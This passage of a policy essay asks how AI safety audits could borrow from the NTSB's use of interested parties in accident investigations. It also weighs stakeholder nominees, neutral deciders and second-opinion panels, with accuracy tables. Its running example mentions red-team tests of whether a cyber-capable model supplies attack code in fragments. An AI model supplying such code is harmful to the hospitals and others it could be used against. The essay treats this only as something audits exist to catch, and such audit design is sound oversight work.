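The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes dispute boards, reports that the great majority of the disputes they hear go no further. This is encouraging, but parties who agree to a board may already be more cooperative than others, and a losing contractor may accept a wrong decision because arbitration would cost more than the sum in dispute. And if an owner and a contractor both want to save money on a bridge, neither will bring any resulting problem to the board, and the people who will drive over it can't. A panel dominated by the developer and the regulator would have the same weakness.

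These examples show that appointees of opposing parties can do technical work together. They provide much less evidence about whether such appointees reach better findings than neutral ones would.

### How American accident investigators use interested parties

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, relies on experts from interested companies but does not let them vote. It has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and 500 other transport accidents a year. According to *The Party System*, the agency's own account, the NTSB adds to its resources by making outside organisations "parties" to an investigation. In a plane crash these usually include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and unions such as the pilots'. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, is automatically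 a party, and the NTSB decides who else may join.

The parties' employees work in groups on subjects such as the engines or the weather, each led by an NTSB investigator. Participants must sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which sets the rules together with its attached guidance. Nobody may withhold relevant information from the agency. Group members must give new facts to the group's leader before telling their own party's coordinator, and the information can't go further inside the company without the lead investigator's permission. Before leaving the scene, every member signs the group's notes and writes down any specific objection the group could not resolve. The leader then drafts a factual report and sends it to the members for comment, but does not need their agreement.

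After that, the parties' role is limited. NTSB staff analyse the facts, and each party may submit its own proposed cause and safety recommendations, which the agency makes public. The board's five members then decide on the cause at a public meeting, where the parties can't speak to them. The president appoints them for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

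In Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999), a former chairman of the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the agency gives the main defence of the system. He argues that every party has a reason to shift the blame, so each attempt to steer the investigation meets an equal and opposite one. The argument for opposed nominees is much the same.

The balance can fail, however. In 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, killing all 230 people aboard. One question was whether the air-conditioning units could heat the fuel tank enough to create flammable vapour. Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies on this, but it did have one. Salon reports that the study was released only after three years, pressure from a senator and a freedom-of-information request. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions.

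A United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in Colorado in 1991, killing 25 people, and investigators narrowed the cause to either the wind or the rudder. Key parts of the rudder system went missing for months before turning up at a United facility, which the NTSB considered an honest mistake. But United and Boeing would presumably both have preferred the wind as the explanation, so their interests did not conflict on the question that mattered most. Boeing later found a flaw in the 737's rudder through its own tests and reported it, which led to a redesign costing more than $100 million.

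The passengers' families had the strongest reason to challenge both companies, but the system excludes them. The NTSB bars anyone who represents claimants or insurers, or who holds a legal position. One defence of this rule is that the agency looks for causes and does not assign liability. Cynthia Lebow, who led a study of the agency, defended it on the grounds that families lack technical expertise and that admitting their lawyers would start a rush to sign up clients. A lawyer for some of the Flight 800 families replied that the families could send experts, which is reasonable, although he had an interest in saying so. Even without the ban, families would struggle to qualify, because parties normally have to send their own specialists and the NTSB hardly ever allows outside consultants.

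### RAND's criticism and what changed

The NTSB's chairman commissioned *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) from RAND, an American research organisation. The study concluded that the party system worked well under most circumstances, but that conflicts of interest could damage, or appear to damage, an investigation's integrity. It found that concern about these conflicts had grown as crashes became more expensive for the companies and the NTSB's findings became more important in court. Lebow and colleagues wanted to keep the parties but also make independent experts from universities and government laboratories full participants.

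That had largely not happened seven years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (January 2007) describes a formal agreement with NASA and close work with military laboratories, but these outside experts mostly played a supporting role and were less involved than the manufacturers, airlines and unions. According to the NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the agency revised its procedures that year mainly to clarify and update them. Companies' employees still help investigators gather facts, and the ban on claimants' representatives remains.

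The NTSB also has limited ways to punish a party. In June 2024, a Boeing executive gave journalists non-public information about the investigation into a door plug that had blown out of a 737 Max 9. The NTSB called this a blatant violation of Boeing's party agreement. ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* reports that Boeing kept its party status but lost access to the investigation's information. The NTSB also barred Boeing from questioning other parties at a hearing that August, but had no power to fine it. Expelling a manufacturer would deprive the investigation of the people who know the aircraft best, so the threat of expulsion is not very credible. An AI law could allow fines and let the lead investigator replace an individual nominee without excluding the stakeholder that chose them.

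Denying parties a vote doesn't stop them from lobbying the people who have one. After the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in 2001, the NTSB's chairman complained of intense pressure from both the airline and Airbus, the manufacturer. The board split over the final wording, with two members dissenting, and reversed the order of causes its staff had recommended. This put more emphasis on the design of the rudder controls and less on the airline's pilot training. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new order matched the board's latest recommendations, which could be an innocent explanation for the change. The chairman said that lobbying had delayed investigations but had not changed their outcomes. An AI scheme should nevertheless ban private contact between stakeholders and the people who decide.

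### Nominees who gather evidence but do not vote

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide an audit into three steps that different bodies can do: developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. They studied nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies are more involved when the potential harm is severe and the information sensitive. They did not measure which regimes worked best, but their division is useful here because stakeholders could take part in the first two steps and leave the third to neutral members.

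In the cyber example, the audit could work like this:

1. The regulator sets the pass mark, such as no more than two successful attacks in 200 attempts.
2. The developer, the regulator and the affected parties each nominate an investigator. The hospitals may hire an outside expert, which the NTSB's rules would make very difficult.
3. A neutral lead investigator writes the test plan. Each nominee may add a fixed number of tests that the others can't veto.
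4. The nominees run the tests together and put every transcript in a shared record. They sign the record, and anyone who disagrees notes the specific transcript or test in dispute.
5. Each nominee submits a proposed finding.
6. Three neutral members, who have had no private contact with the stakeholders, vote on whether the safeguards pass.

This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of opposed investigators, because in Dewatripont and Tirole's model that benefit comes from the search for evidence, not from voting. The developer's nominee could still argue for easy tests but could not stop the hospitals' nominee from running hard ones.

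In the earlier voting model, a panel of two half-loyal nominees and a neutral chair is right 82.4% of the time. If the nominees lose their votes and the chair decides alone, accuracy falls only to 80%. If three neutral members decide, it rises to 89.6%, provided their errors are independent. These figures exclude the value of the evidence the nominees find, which would help under any of the three arrangements.

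The scheme's main drawback is that it needs seven people instead of three, in a field with few evaluators. The three who vote would not have to run tests, so some could come from fields such as aviation safety or hospital security. They would then depend more on the investigators' explanations, and a skilled nominee of the developer might mislead them.

Stakeholders would also lose some protection if their nominees couldn't vote. The best argument for party appointment was that it protects parties who don't trust the appointing body from a tribunal that goes badly wrong. A nominee without a vote can record an objection but can't help outvote a captured board, so a developer may be less willing to join a voluntary scheme.

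The NTSB is also an imperfect model because it mostly explains accidents that have already happened and can't impose its recommendations. It urged the FAA to require child seats for children under two on airliners, but the FAA refused, arguing that the cost of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous. The two agencies could agree on what happens to an unrestrained child in a crash and still disagree about the rule. In an AI audit, measuring a risk is likewise separate from deciding whether to accept it, so the regulator should set the pass mark before the nominees begin.

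### Sending contested findings to a second panel

Kalkar and colleagues would let a company challenge an audit after the IVO reports its findings. The company can fix problems or dispute the findings with reasons. The IVO retests any fixes and checks that they haven't broken something else. If a technical dispute remains, the administrator of the pooled fund chooses a "skilled IVO panel" of one or more other IVOs to review it. The panel receives only the parts of the report relevant to the dispute, and unresolved issues stay visible in the record. Kalkar and colleagues treat audit findings as evidence for regulators and courts, which decide what to do about them.

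A second panel that meets only when there is a dispute would be cheaper than having stakeholder investigators in every audit. It also needs no nominees, so affiliation with a stakeholder is less of a concern. But the reviewers have a different conflict of interest, because they compete with the original IVO for work from the same fund. They might be harsh on a rival, or go easy on one that could review them next time.

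A second panel is also better at correcting a misreading than at noticing an omission. If the IVO never tested whether the cyber model would supply attack code in pieces, the reviewers could still find every conclusion in the report reasonable. They could run new tests, but someone would first have to suspect that a test was missing. An investigator working for the hospitals during the original audit would be more likely to notice the omission.

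The more serious problem is that Kalkar and colleagues give the developer a defined opportunity to dispute findings but give affected parties no equivalent right. A credible complaint could still lead the oversight body to check the IVO's work. A developer will dispute an unfavourable finding and accept a lenient one, so reviews would mostly correct mistakes that hurt the developer.

Suppose the original IVO is right 80% of the time and a review panel of three neutral members is right 89.6% of the time. Assume also that their errors are independent, that anyone entitled to a review asks for one after losing, and that the regulator follows the second opinion:

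| Who can ask for a review | Audit recognises an unsafe model | Audit clears a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 80% |
| Developer only | 71.7% | 97.9% |
| Developer and affected parties | 89.6% | 89.6% |

If only the developer can request a review, the audit catches fewer unsafe models than it would with no reviews, even though the reviewers are more accurate than the original IVO. The affected parties therefore need the same right, and enough access to the findings to know when to use it.

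The two designs would work well together. In the cyber audit, suppose the investigators agree on 197 of the 200 transcripts, but the hospitals' nominee objects that the other three contain working code in pieces. The agreed transcripts include two successful attacks, so the three disputed ones determine whether the model passes. The fund administrator could send them to a second panel, along with the definition of a successful attack that everyone accepted beforehand. The review might take a few days, and the developer could limit the model to vetted security firms in the meantime. If the hospitals instead objected that two successful attacks in 200 was too many, the second panel should send the question back to the regulator, because more technical expertise would not settle it.
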